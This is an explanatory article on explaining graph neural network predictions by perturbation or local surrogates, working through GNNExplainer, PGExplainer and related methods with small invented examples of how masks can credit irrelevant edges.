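# Explaining graph neural networks by perturbation or by local surrogate, and how perturbation can credit irrelevant inputs

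## Graph models and the two ways of explaining them

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, papers joined by citations, or people joined by friendships. Each node usually has features, which are numbers that describe it, such as a code for an atom's element. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining messages from the node's neighbours. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) lists healthcare, drug design, recommender systems and fraud detection among the uses of GNNs.

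It is hard to tell from a GNN's weights why it made a prediction, so researchers have built explainers. An explainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and identifies which parts of the input mattered. One way to build an explainer is to alter the input graph and measure how the output changes. Another is to fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour near the case in question and inspect that model. The two approaches overlap, and both can credit an input that had no effect on the prediction.

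### Message passing on three nodes

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes each layer of a GNN as three computations. The layer first computes a message for each pair of connected nodes from their current vectors. It then aggregates the messages that reach each node, for instance by adding them. Finally, it updates each node's vector by combining the aggregated message with the node's current vector.

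Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, work with a common version in which the message is simply the neighbour's vector and the aggregation is a sum:

$$h_i^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i^{(k-1)} + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j^{(k-1)} + b\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $k$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The weights $W_1$ apply to the node's own vector and $W_2$ to what arrives along the edges, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. (Each layer may have its own weights.)

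Suppose three nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C, with a single feature each: 1, 2 and 4. The model has two layers, both with $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged.

| Node | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 4.25 |
| B | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 4.5 | 4.5 + 0.5 × (2 + 5) = 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 7.25 |

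After one layer, A's value depends only on A and B. After two, it also depends on C, whose feature reaches A through B. Removing the edge B–C would change A's final value from 4.25 to 3.25, even though that edge does not touch A. In general, a GNN with k layers draws on nodes up to k steps away. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. It contains everything that can affect the prediction at that node, so an explainer does not need to search outside it.

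In node classification, the GNN turns each node's final vector into a label for that node. Suppose a node belongs to class 1 when its final value exceeds 4. Then A is in class 1, but would not be without the edge B–C. Ying and colleagues built a node-classification test by attaching 80 small house-shaped patterns, or motifs, to a random graph of 300 nodes. The GNN has to label every node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. In graph classification, the GNN first combines the final vectors of all the nodes, for example by adding them, which gives 19.5 here. It then assigns one label to the whole graph. A standard dataset for this task is MUTAG, which contains 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium.

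Explanations of such predictions list edges, nodes or features. For node A, a list of edges would contain A–B and B–C, and a list of nodes B and C. A list of features contains properties that any node can have. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) uses the citation network Cora in its experiments. In Cora, each of 1,433 features marks whether a certain word occurs in a paper, so an explanation by features is a list of words and does not show which citation mattered. An explanation by edges can identify a group of atoms in a molecule, but not a word in a paper.

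### Irrelevant to the model, irrelevant to the task

The complaint that an explainer has credited an "irrelevant" input can mean two different things.

An input is irrelevant to the model if it does not affect the GNN's output on any graph of the kind the GNN was built for. If $W_2$ is zero in the example above, every edge is irrelevant in this sense, because A stays at 1 whatever its connections are. An explainer that then gives the edge B–C a positive score is wrong about the GNN. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), a paper on explaining models in general, uses "irrelevant" for features that the model did not use. It connects this to an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature must receive zero credit if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. Dummy covers all possible values, including combinations that no real case contains. The definition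 above deliberately covers only the kind of graph the GNN was built for, because a GNN can respond to half an edge even where its output is the same with the whole edge as without it.

An input is irrelevant to the task if it carries no information about the true label. For example, a molecule's bonds add no information about its molar mass once its atoms are known. But a GNN trained to predict molar mass may have learned to use the bonds anyway. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested for this with an artificial task in which the label depended only on the sum of the node features and the edges were random. The GNN reached 94.5% accuracy when trained on the graphs, while the same architecture reached 97.5% when trained on the same nodes without edges. The first GNN could have ignored the edges and matched the higher figure by setting $W_2$ to zero, but it did not learn to do so. An explainer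 that credits some of those random edges may therefore be describing the GNN correctly, though the experiment does not show which edges affected which predictions.

The literature does not consistently distinguish inputs that are irrelevant to the task from inputs that the model does not use. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) divides a graph into an explanatory part and the remaining "task-irrelevant edges for predictions made by the GNN", a phrase that combines both meanings. Huang and colleagues add ten noise features to every node before training and, in one experiment, count these as useless to the trained model. In another, they add ten noise features to simulate models that do rely on spurious relations. Good test accuracy does not show whether a model uses the noise features. Benchmarks with planted motifs have the same weakness, and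 *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explainers, acknowledges that it is not always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth to reach its decision.

### Two choices, two families

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods for explaining single predictions into four branches, a division the field still uses. Two branches use the GNN's internals, either its gradients and hidden features or a layer-by-layer decomposition of the output score. Perturbation methods monitor how the prediction changes as the input changes. Surrogate methods sample a dataset around the case and fit a simple model to it.

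The label "perturbation" describes the inputs on which an explainer runs the GNN, and "surrogate" describes what the explainer does with the outputs. Every method in either family involves both choices, and a method can fit both labels.

A perturbation explainer runs the GNN on altered copies of the input graph and computes importance directly from the outputs. The best-known kind is the mask learner. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, multiplies edges and features by adjustable weights, tunes the weights so that the masked graph keeps the GNN's prediction, and reports them as importance. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, trains one network to produce edge weights for many predictions, so it can explain a new one without retraining.

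A local surrogate explainer collects the GNN's outputs on cases near the one being explained, fits a simpler model to these inputs and outputs, and reports the simpler model's coefficients or structure. The nearby cases can be altered graphs or, as in Huang and colleagues' GraphLIME, the unaltered neighbours of the node being explained.

Three further surrogates do alter the graph. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) estimates Shapley values, a game-theoretic measure that credits each input with its average contribution over all the combinations of inputs it could join. *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) fits a second GNN to the outputs of the one being explained.

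| Method | Graphs on which it queries the GNN | How outputs become importance | What it lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Altered: edge weights between 0 and 1, masked features | Learned mask | Edges, features |
| PGExplainer | Altered: sampled edge weights between 0 and 1 | Mask from a trained network | Edges |
| GraphLIME | **Unaltered graph only** | Coefficients of HSIC Lasso, a sparse feature-selection method | Features |
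| PGM-Explainer | Altered: features of random nodes set to the mean | Structure of a Bayesian network | Nodes |
| GraphSVX | Altered: some nodes cut off, some features set to expected values | Coefficients of a weighted linear regression | Nodes, features |
| RelEx | Altered: connected subgraphs around the node | Mask learned on the second GNN | Nodes, edges |

GraphLIME differs from the other three surrogates in the table because it leaves the graph unchanged. Duval and Malliaros show this by fitting these methods, apart from RelEx, into a common pipeline in which one component generates masks, a second turns the masks into a new graph for the GNN, and a third produces the explanation. In GraphLIME, the second component returns the original features and edges, and the mask only selects which neighbour's features and prediction to record next. The other three surrogates choose their queries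 much as a perturbation method does. For example, PGM-Explainer gives each node a fixed chance of having its features overwritten, runs the GNN, and records whether the prediction has changed significantly.

RelEx belongs to both families. It samples subgraphs outward from the node being explained, so that near neighbours appear more often than distant ones, and trains a second GNN on the original model's outputs. It then learns a mask, as GNNExplainer does, but on the second GNN. Yuan and colleagues object that this stacks one approximation on another when the mask could be learned directly on the original model. Zhang and colleagues answer that GNNExplainer needs the gradients of the model it explains, while their method needs only the outputs and so can explain models that have no usable gradients. That is an advantage for someone who can query a model but not inspect its internals, though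 the objection looks right when the GNN is fully accessible.

Because the two families overlap, authors classify the same method differently. Kakkad and colleagues group PGM-Explainer, GraphSVX and RelEx with the surrogates, whereas *GInX-Eval* (2023), a paper on testing explainers, lists PGM-Explainer among the perturbation-based methods. Both classifications are defensible, but the two middle columns of the table are more useful than the family name for predicting how an explainer will go wrong.

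### Distribution shift

An explainer may query a GNN on graphs unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch called distribution shift. In the example, giving the edge B–C a weight of 0.5 leaves A at 3.75, which takes it out of class 1. The arithmetic is well defined, but if every training graph had whole edges, training did not determine what the GNN should do with half of one. Cutting nodes off or overwriting their features with averages can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data. The GNN's output on such a graph may reflect how unusual the graph is as much as the importance of whatever the explainer removed. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a linear GNN can train on unlimited data, with labels that do not depend on the edges, and still get at least a quarter of cases wrong on a different distribution of graphs with the same node features. Their proof relies on test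 graphs with isolated nodes, which GraphSVX also creates when it cuts nodes off. The theorem concerns accuracy rather than explanations, and it does not show that such failures are common.

Querying only real cases avoids the shift but has a drawback, familiar from a long dispute about Shapley values for ordinary tabular data. An "interventional" method sets a feature to a new value regardless of the others, so it "routinely evaluates feature combinations that never arise in practice" (*ExplainerPFN*, 2026). A "conditional" method fills in missing features with values that plausibly accompany the known ones, which keeps it close to the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, reports that statisticians still disagree about which to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the interventional approach for almost every purpose, because the conditional one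 confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that, for risk management at least, interventional values put implausibly large weight on highly correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* points out that the conditional approach can even credit a feature the model never used, if that feature is correlated with one it did use.

GraphLIME does not compute Shapley values, but it has the same problem with correlated features. If two words tend to occur together in the papers around a given node, and the GNN responds to only one of them, the recorded features and predictions may not show which one. Altering one word at a time would show this, but it requires running the GNN on inputs that don't correspond to real papers.

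## Learning a mask with GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the input graph on which the GNN still makes the same prediction. Trying every part is infeasible because even 100 edges have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight and tunes these weights by gradient descent, while keeping the GNN's own weights fixed.

### The procedure

To explain why a GNN put a node in class $\hat y$, Ying and colleagues proceed as follows.

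1. Extract the node's computation graph. Its adjacency matrix $A_c$ has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere. (In graph classification, use the whole graph.)
2. Create a mask $M$ with one random number near zero for each edge.
3. Turn each number into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps zero to 0.5. Multiply the adjacency matrix by these weights, entry by entry, to get $A_c \odot \sigma(M)$.
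4. Run the GNN on this weighted graph and record the probability of $\hat y$.
5. Compute a loss from that probability and two penalties, change $M$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3.
6. After 100 to 300 rounds, remove the edges with low weights and report the rest.

Two widely used GNN libraries handle step 1 differently. In DGL (the Deep Graph Library), the user states the number of layers and the code cuts out the neighbourhood. PyTorch Geometric runs the GNN on the whole graph and, after the first round, discards edges whose gradient is exactly zero. For edges, both use the same loss:

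$$L(M) = -\log P(\hat y \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M)) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_e H(\omega_e)$$

Here $\omega_e$ is the weight of edge $e$, $|E|$ is the number of edges, and $H(\omega) = -\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$ is the entropy of a weight. The size penalty, with $\alpha = 0.005$ by default, increases with every unit of weight. The entropy penalty, with $\beta = 1$, is highest at a weight of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it favours weights close to 0 or 1.

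A small invented example, the two-edge model, shows how the loss behaves. A node has a motif edge with weight $m$ and a background edge with weight $b$. The GNN's score for class 1 is $4m - 2$, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. In this version of the model, the background edge has no effect at any weight.

| $m$ | $b$ | Probability of class 1 | Negative log | Size penalty | Entropy penalty | Loss |
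|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 1.391 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.137 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.132 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.005 | 0 | 2.132 |

Keeping only the motif edge gives the lowest loss. Keeping the background edge as well raises the loss by just 0.005, and that small difference is the only thing pushing the optimization to drop it.

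### From mutual information to the loss

Ying and colleagues start from a more general definition of importance. They want the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\max_{G_S} MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

The term $H(Y)$ is constant because the GNN is fixed, so the task is to minimise the conditional entropy:

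$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid G_S, X_S}\left[\log P(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)\right]$$

Conditional entropy measures how unsure the GNN is, regardless of which class it favours. In the two-edge model, class 1 has a probability of 0.88 with the motif edge and 0.12 without it. The entropy is 0.365 either way, so it does not distinguish the explanation from its opposite. For users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class, Ying and colleagues instead use the negative log probability of that class as the loss, which is 0.127 with the motif edge and 2.127 without it. The libraries implement this version. It is better for explaining a given prediction because it measures how strongly the model favours that class rather than how certain the model is overall.

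Several approximations then make it possible to choose a subgraph by gradient descent. One is to allow fractional edges, which make the loss differentiable. However, a GNN trained without fractional edges may respond to one as if it were new evidence.

Ying and colleagues also treat edges as independent. They regard the subgraph as random, with each edge present with a probability equal to its weight, regardless of which other edges are present. One number per edge then describes a distribution of subgraphs, but this distribution cannot represent "both of these edges or neither". The same paper mentions tasks in which an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle.

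Ying and colleagues also replace the average loss over the random subgraphs with the loss on the average graph, which is the weighted graph in step 3. They justify this by Jensen's inequality, which requires the loss to be a convex function of the edge weights. They concede that GNNs do not meet this condition and rely on their observation that the procedure often finds good explanations anyway. They also call the new objective an upper bound, but Jensen's inequality would make it a lower bound, because a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. In the two-edge model, if the motif edge is present half the time, the average negative log probability is 1.127, while a motif edge of weight 0.5 gives 0.693. So even if the loss were convex, a low loss on the weighted graph would not guarantee a low average loss on the random subgraphs.

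The last approximation is the threshold, which is needed because the loss is computed on a graph with fractional edges but the user sees a subgraph of whole ones. Ying and colleagues choose the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a preset size, and for node classification they keep only the connected piece that contains the node. Their procedure does not run the GNN again on this final subgraph, but doing so is worthwhile because the prediction can differ from the one on the weighted graph. Hard-mask methods need no threshold, since they keep or remove whole edges.

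### Masking features

GNNExplainer can learn a feature mask $F$ at the same time, with one entry per feature that applies to every node in the subgraph. Ying and colleagues point out that simply multiplying the features by $F$, so that an entry of 0 sets a feature to zero, can miss an important feature whose value is already close to zero. For example, a GNN might classify a paper partly by the absence of a certain word. The feature for that word is 0 and stays 0 whatever the mask entry is, so the mask cannot show that the absence matters.

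Their remedy is to replace a masked feature with a random value $Z$ from among the values that the feature takes across the nodes:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

With $F = 1$ the feature keeps its value, and with $F = 0$ it becomes $Z$. If 30% of the nodes have the word, masking the feature inserts the word in 30% of draws. The GNN's prediction then gets worse, and the loss pushes $F$ back up. The formula is interventional, so it can create papers with implausible combinations of words.

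Unlike the published method, the common libraries PyTorch Geometric and DGL draw no random values. They multiply the features by the sigmoid of the mask, which shrinks masked features towards zero. A word that is absent from every paper in the neighbourhood therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, and its score is no evidence of whether the GNN relies on its absence. Anyone who wants the published behaviour has to change the line of code that does this multiplication. In DIG, another library, feature masking is off by default.

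### Penalties, steps and seeds

The user of GNNExplainer sets the size penalty, the number of steps, the threshold and the random seed, and a poor choice of any of them can change the explanation.

Leaving the entropy penalty aside, an edge's weight rises only if this lowers the prediction loss by more than $\alpha$ per unit of weight. If $\alpha$ is too high, all the weights fall, and so does the probability of $\hat y$ on the masked graph. If it is too low, most weights stay high and the explanation is nearly the whole neighbourhood. The right value depends on the graph, because the penalty is a sum over edges. At the start of a run on 1,000 edges, the penalty is about 2.5, while the prediction loss is 0.69 if $\hat y$ has a probability of 50%. PyTorch Geometric recommends adjusting $\alpha$ to the average number of edges per node. However, all GNNExplainer objects in its code share one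 dictionary of penalties, so a script that creates two explainers to compare two settings will run both with the later setting.

How far the mask can move from its starting values depends on both the number of steps and the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser in both libraries, changes a mask entry by roughly the learning rate at each step as long as the entry's gradient keeps the same sign. With the default of 100 steps at 0.01, an entry that starts at zero can reach about 1 or −1, which corresponds to a weight of 0.73 or 0.27. A molecule example in the DGL documentation ends with seven feature weights between 0.24 and 0.30, about what they would be if all seven entries had decreased throughout the run. Scores this close together suggest that the run needs more steps or a higher learning rate. In one experiment, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure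 that the mask converged (*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*).

The threshold affects how definite the result looks more than it affects the ranking of edges. If many weights lie close to the threshold, changing it slightly gives a noticeably different subgraph. A histogram of the weights can reveal this before the explanation is drawn.

The seed sets the random starting mask, and it matters most for edges with little effect on the prediction. In the two-edge model, only the penalties act on the background edge:

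$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \alpha - \frac{\beta}{|E|} \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The size penalty pushes $b$ down with a constant force of 0.005. The entropy penalty pushes it away from 0.5, towards whichever end is nearer. With two edges, the entropy penalty outweighs the size penalty and $b$ rises if the background edge's entry in $M$ starts above 0.01, which happens for about half of all seeds. Given enough steps, $b$ then ends near 1, about the same as the motif edge's value. PyTorch Geometric would discard this edge because its gradient is exactly zero, but would keep an edge with a very slight effect. He and colleagues derive the same gradient for the entropy penalty and note that on average it has no effect at the start. The penalty still pushes some edges up and others down, and these effects cancel in the average.

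Another example in the DGL documentation appears to show this happening. It explains one node of Cora with a one-layer GNN, so only edges that end at that node can affect the prediction. The neighbourhood has four nodes and twelve directed edges, of which at most four can end at that node, including a link from the node to itself. Seven edges have weights above 0.8, and the other five are below 0.15, so at least three of the seven cannot have influenced the prediction. The example is meant to show the syntax, and its model has had little training, but more training would not change which edges can affect the prediction. Larger neighbourhoods are less prone to this problem, since the entropy penalty's force on each edge shrinks as the number of edges grows. With 1,000 edges, a mask entry would have to start above 5 to overcome the size penalty.

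GNNExplainer can also find different subgraphs that each preserve the prediction when it is run with different seeds. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, ran it twice on a GNN that had classified a sentence about a film as positive. One run highlighted "definitely win some hearts", and the other highlighted "win academy awards", from a clause saying the film would not win any.

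Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the six top-ranked edges differed across five runs. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset of a tree with small grids attached, GNNExplainer's explanations differed by an average of 4.39 edges. Swapping one edge for another presumably counts as two differences, so about two of the six edges changed from run to run. Accuracy over the whole dataset varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points around 86.2. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a single explanation is stable. They used 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so unfinished optimisation may account for some of the variation. Running several seeds and keeping the edges that recur is a simple precaution, but errors caused by the GNN's response to fractional edges can also recur.

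### PGExplainer's shared mask predictor

GNNExplainer starts afresh for every prediction, whereas Luo and colleagues train a single network for many. For each edge, this network takes the vectors that the GNN has computed for the two end nodes on the original graph, and returns a number $\omega_{ij}$. To explain the class of a node $v$, it takes that node's vector too, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another:

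$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, and its parameters are the same for every edge and every prediction. During training, PGExplainer draws random edge weights:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. For example, with $\omega_{ij} = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the weight is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.9998 at 0.1. The GNN runs on several graphs sampled this way for each prediction, and training adjusts PGExplainer's own network to keep the class probabilities close to the original ones. The penalties on size and entropy also apply. Yuan and colleagues judge that introduced evidence affects PGExplainer much less than GNNExplainer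 because the sampled edge weights are often close to 0 or 1, though the problem does not disappear.

Once trained, the network explains a new prediction in a single pass over the edges. Luo and colleagues report that this is up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, a figure that counts GNNExplainer's optimisation but not the time to train PGExplainer. In graph classification, the shared network must give the same score to two edges whose end nodes have the same vectors. If a molecule contains two identical groups and either would be enough for the prediction, PGExplainer therefore cannot select just one. The seed still affects PGExplainer's explanations, but less than it affects GNNExplainer's. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the distance between PGExplainer runs on Tree-Grid was 1.38 edges. The two methods were closer on the molecules of MUTAG, where the distance was 3.42 for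 PGExplainer and 4.78 for GNNExplainer.

### When a mask agrees with simpler scores

Two simpler scores, the edge gradient and occlusion, need no optimisation. The edge gradient is the rate at which the GNN's output changes as an edge's weight moves away from 1. Occlusion is the change in output when the edge is removed. He and colleagues prove several results relating these scores to GNNExplainer, for GNNs that add up their neighbours' messages and choose between two classes.

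For a GNN with a single linear layer, the output is a sum of one contribution from each neighbour. Mutual information is then highest when the explanation keeps exactly the neighbours whose contributions favour the predicted class. Edge gradients and occlusion give identical scores here, and GNNExplainer's mask records only whether each score is positive. If three edges contribute 3, 0.1 and −2, the ideal mask is 1, 1 and 0.

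For deeper GNNs, the result applies only to edges for which the output keeps rising or keeps falling as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. The best weight is 1 if the output rises and 0 if it falls. The proof considers one edge at a time and leaves out the penalties. It does not cover an edge whose gradient changes sign over that range, or one whose gradient is zero, like the background edge in the two-edge model.

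He and colleagues also prove that edge gradients equal occlusion in linear GNNs of any depth, provided that each edge has a separate weight in each layer. If an edge's weight is shared across layers, it can affect a message more than once, which makes the output nonlinear in that weight. This result concerns only those two simple scores, not GNNExplainer's usual mask. None of the proofs covers PGExplainer, a kind of explainer that He and colleagues leave to future work.

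They then checked how often the condition on signs holds, using three GNN architectures with one to five layers. As the weight went from 1 to 0, few edge gradients changed sign in node classification but almost all did in graph classification, so the theory gives little assurance for graph classification. The cosine similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and the signs of the gradients was 0.998 in a one-layer test and 0.85 in a four-layer test (1 would mean identical up to scale).

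Where the match holds, a high mask value shows that an edge helped the prediction, but not by how much. A low value can mean that the edge counted against the prediction or that it had no effect. For a GNN with two classes, He and colleagues suggest running GNNExplainer a second time with the other class as the target. In their one-layer test, subtracting the second mask from the first gave a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. Computing the gradients directly takes less computation, so it makes sense to do that first and then see what the learned mask adds.

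### The original accuracy claims

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer by treating the edges of planted motifs as the right answers and the mask weights as predictions. They reported that it beat scores from gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. When they extracted subgraphs in these tests, they set the explanation size to the true size of the motif, which a user would not normally know. A year later, Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer improved on the best earlier method by up to 13.0% in node classification and 24.7% in graph classification.

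These figures are now mainly of historical interest. When Zhao and colleagues reran GNNExplainer, it scored higher than the gradient method's published figures on three datasets, including Tree-Grid (86.2 against 61.2), but lower on MUTAG (74.9 against 78.3). According to He and colleagues, gradient-based saliency maps are a consistently strong baseline and often do better than more elaborate explainers.

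The MUTAG scores also depend on what counts as a right answer. Ying and colleagues presented it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues counted carbon rings as a mistake because they occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. Neither paper established whether the GNN used the rings.

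## Why masking can give credit to an irrelevant input

A mask learner queries the GNN on altered graphs, which exposes it to distribution shift. If the GNN gives a high score to an altered graph that contains only background edges, the mask learner's loss will favour those edges, even if they don't affect the GNN's predictions on real graphs.

### When the background edge scores higher

A new version of the two-edge model shows how this happens. As before, $m$ is the weight of the motif edge and $b$ the weight of the background edge. The score for class 1 is now

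$$f(m, b) = 2m + 3\max(0,\ b - 2m)$$

and the GNN predicts class 1 when the score exceeds 1.

| Motif edge $m$ | Background edge $b$ | Occurs in the data? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | **Never** | 3 |

On the three graphs that occur, the score is $2m$, so the background edge is irrelevant to the model. The edge affects the score only when $b$ is greater than $2m$, which is not true of any of these graphs.

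A one-layer GNN can compute this function. After the layer, the node's vector needs two entries, $\max(0, 2m)$ and $\max(0, b - 2m)$, and the output is the first plus three times the second. The second entry is zero on every training graph, so the gradient for the factor of 3 is also zero. Training therefore leaves this factor near its random starting value, unless a separate penalty on large weights shrinks it. Test accuracy does not reveal the factor, because the second entry is zero on the test graphs too.

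The first graph in the table has both edges and a score of 2. In the common GNNExplainer libraries, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the predicted class rises, even above its original value. If the mask may keep only one edge, keeping the motif edge gives a score of 2 and keeping the background edge gives 3, so the loss is lower for the background edge. The size and entropy penalties are the same for both choices. A soft mask can also rank the edges wrongly. With weights of 0.2 for the motif edge and 0.9 for the background edge, the score is 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.9, which is close to the original.

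The explainer's result does not explain why the GNN put this graph in class 1, because removing the background edge from this graph leaves the score at 2. The result is arguably still true of the function, which does respond to $b$ when $m$ is zero, and it would be useful to someone looking for inputs that break the GNN.

Whether this failure occurs depends on the explainer's objective. If the objective is to match the original score of 2, the explainer selects the motif edge, which alone scores exactly 2, whereas the background edge scores higher. PGExplainer is trained with an objective of this kind. However, matching works here only because the factor is 3. If the factor were 2, the background edge alone would also score 2, and the objective would not distinguish between the two edges.

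Whether the background edge gets credit also depends on the search. GNNExplainer starts with both weights near 0.5, where $b$ is less than $2m$. At that point, raising $m$ raises the score and changing $b$ does nothing, so gradient descent moves towards the motif edge and misses the wrong answer, even though that answer has the lower loss. A search that starts from an empty graph and adds whichever whole edge raises the score most will add the background edge first.

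The two simpler scores from the previous section, the edge gradient and occlusion, do better on the background edge because both give it zero. The edge gradient, measured on the original graph, also correctly gives the motif edge 2. But occlusion makes the motif edge look harmful, because removing it produces the graph that never occurs and raises the score from 2 to 3.

Masking can take a GNN outside its training data in several ways. It can give edges fractional weights, leave a subgraph that never occurs on its own, set a feature to zero when zero is itself a meaningful value, or shrink the messages between nodes. These often happen together, but fixing one may not fix the others.

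### Fractional edges

Yuan and colleagues call the first of these problems "introduced evidence". Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the graph. They consider hard masks free of the problem because such masks introduce no new numerical values.

A different invented GNN isolates the effect. Its score is $2m$ plus a term that is zero at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ but rises to 3 at $b = 0.5$. This GNN gives the right answer for every graph with whole edges. The background edge alone scores 0, as it should, but half a background edge alone scores 3.

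GNNExplainer's entropy penalty discourages weights near 0.5, but the code divides it by the number of edges, so one such weight adds less to the loss in a larger graph. Suppose the model's probability is the sigmoid of the score minus 1. The correct mask gives the motif edge a weight of 1, a wrong mask gives a background edge a weight of 0.5, and both give every other edge a weight of zero. With the default penalties, the correct mask has the lower loss in a graph of two or three edges, but the wrong mask has the lower loss in a graph of four or more.

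In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025, revised 2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues tested how a real GNN responds to fractional edges. They used BA-2motifs, a dataset of 1,000 synthetic graphs, each with a random base and an attached motif. The motif is either a house or a five-node cycle, and the GNN has to tell which. They trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, on graphs with whole edges. Then they gave all the motif edges one weight and all the base edges another, and measured accuracy for many pairs of weights. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, the GCN classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.3.

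This mask ranks the edges correctly and would look like a good explanation to a user. But the mask learner's loss penalises the mask for changing the class. Raising the weights of the base edges back towards 1 would restore the prediction, but would also credit those edges. Chen and colleagues do not show an explainer taking these steps, so their example shows that the query is unreliable, not that credit is misplaced.

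Chen and colleagues also observed that the GNN's robustness varied substantially with its random initialisation, so they trained a new GNN for each of their ten seeds. Robustness would vary this way if responses to unfamiliar graphs were partly left over from initialisation, like the factor of 3 in the two-edge model.

On MUTAG, accuracy could stay high even when the edges of the labelled chemical groups were weak and the other edges were strong. Chen and colleagues suspect that the GCN relied on spurious background structure. If so, an explainer that credits the background describes the model correctly, even though the benchmark counts this as an error.

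Accuracy was also low when the labelled edges kept their full weight and the other edges had almost none. That is close to a hard mask, so fractional weights can't be the only problem.

### Subgraphs that never occur alone

A hard mask has no fractional values but can still produce a graph unlike any in the training data. For example, removing atoms and bonds from a molecule can leave a fragment that breaks the rules of valency.

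Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, measured how far predictions fall when only the correct subgraph remains. Their synthetic dataset TR3 has 3,000 graphs, each a random tree with a motif attached (a house, a cycle or a crane). The GNN gave the right class an average probability of 0.958 on full graphs but only 0.438 on the motifs alone, compared with 0.333 for guessing among the three classes. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the average fell from 0.982 to 0.408.

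One TR3 graph has the same ordering as the two-edge model. The GNN classified the full graph as a house. It gave that class a probability of 0.21 when the input was only the house, and 0.70 when the input was another subgraph that carried less information about the class. An explainer that looks for the subgraph with the highest class probability would select the less informative one.

Wu and colleagues also found that the GNN classified a variety of TR3 subgraphs as cycles. If the GNN defaults to "cycle", almost any subgraph would appear sufficient to explain a "cycle" prediction, while even the correct subgraph would appear insufficient to explain a "house" prediction.

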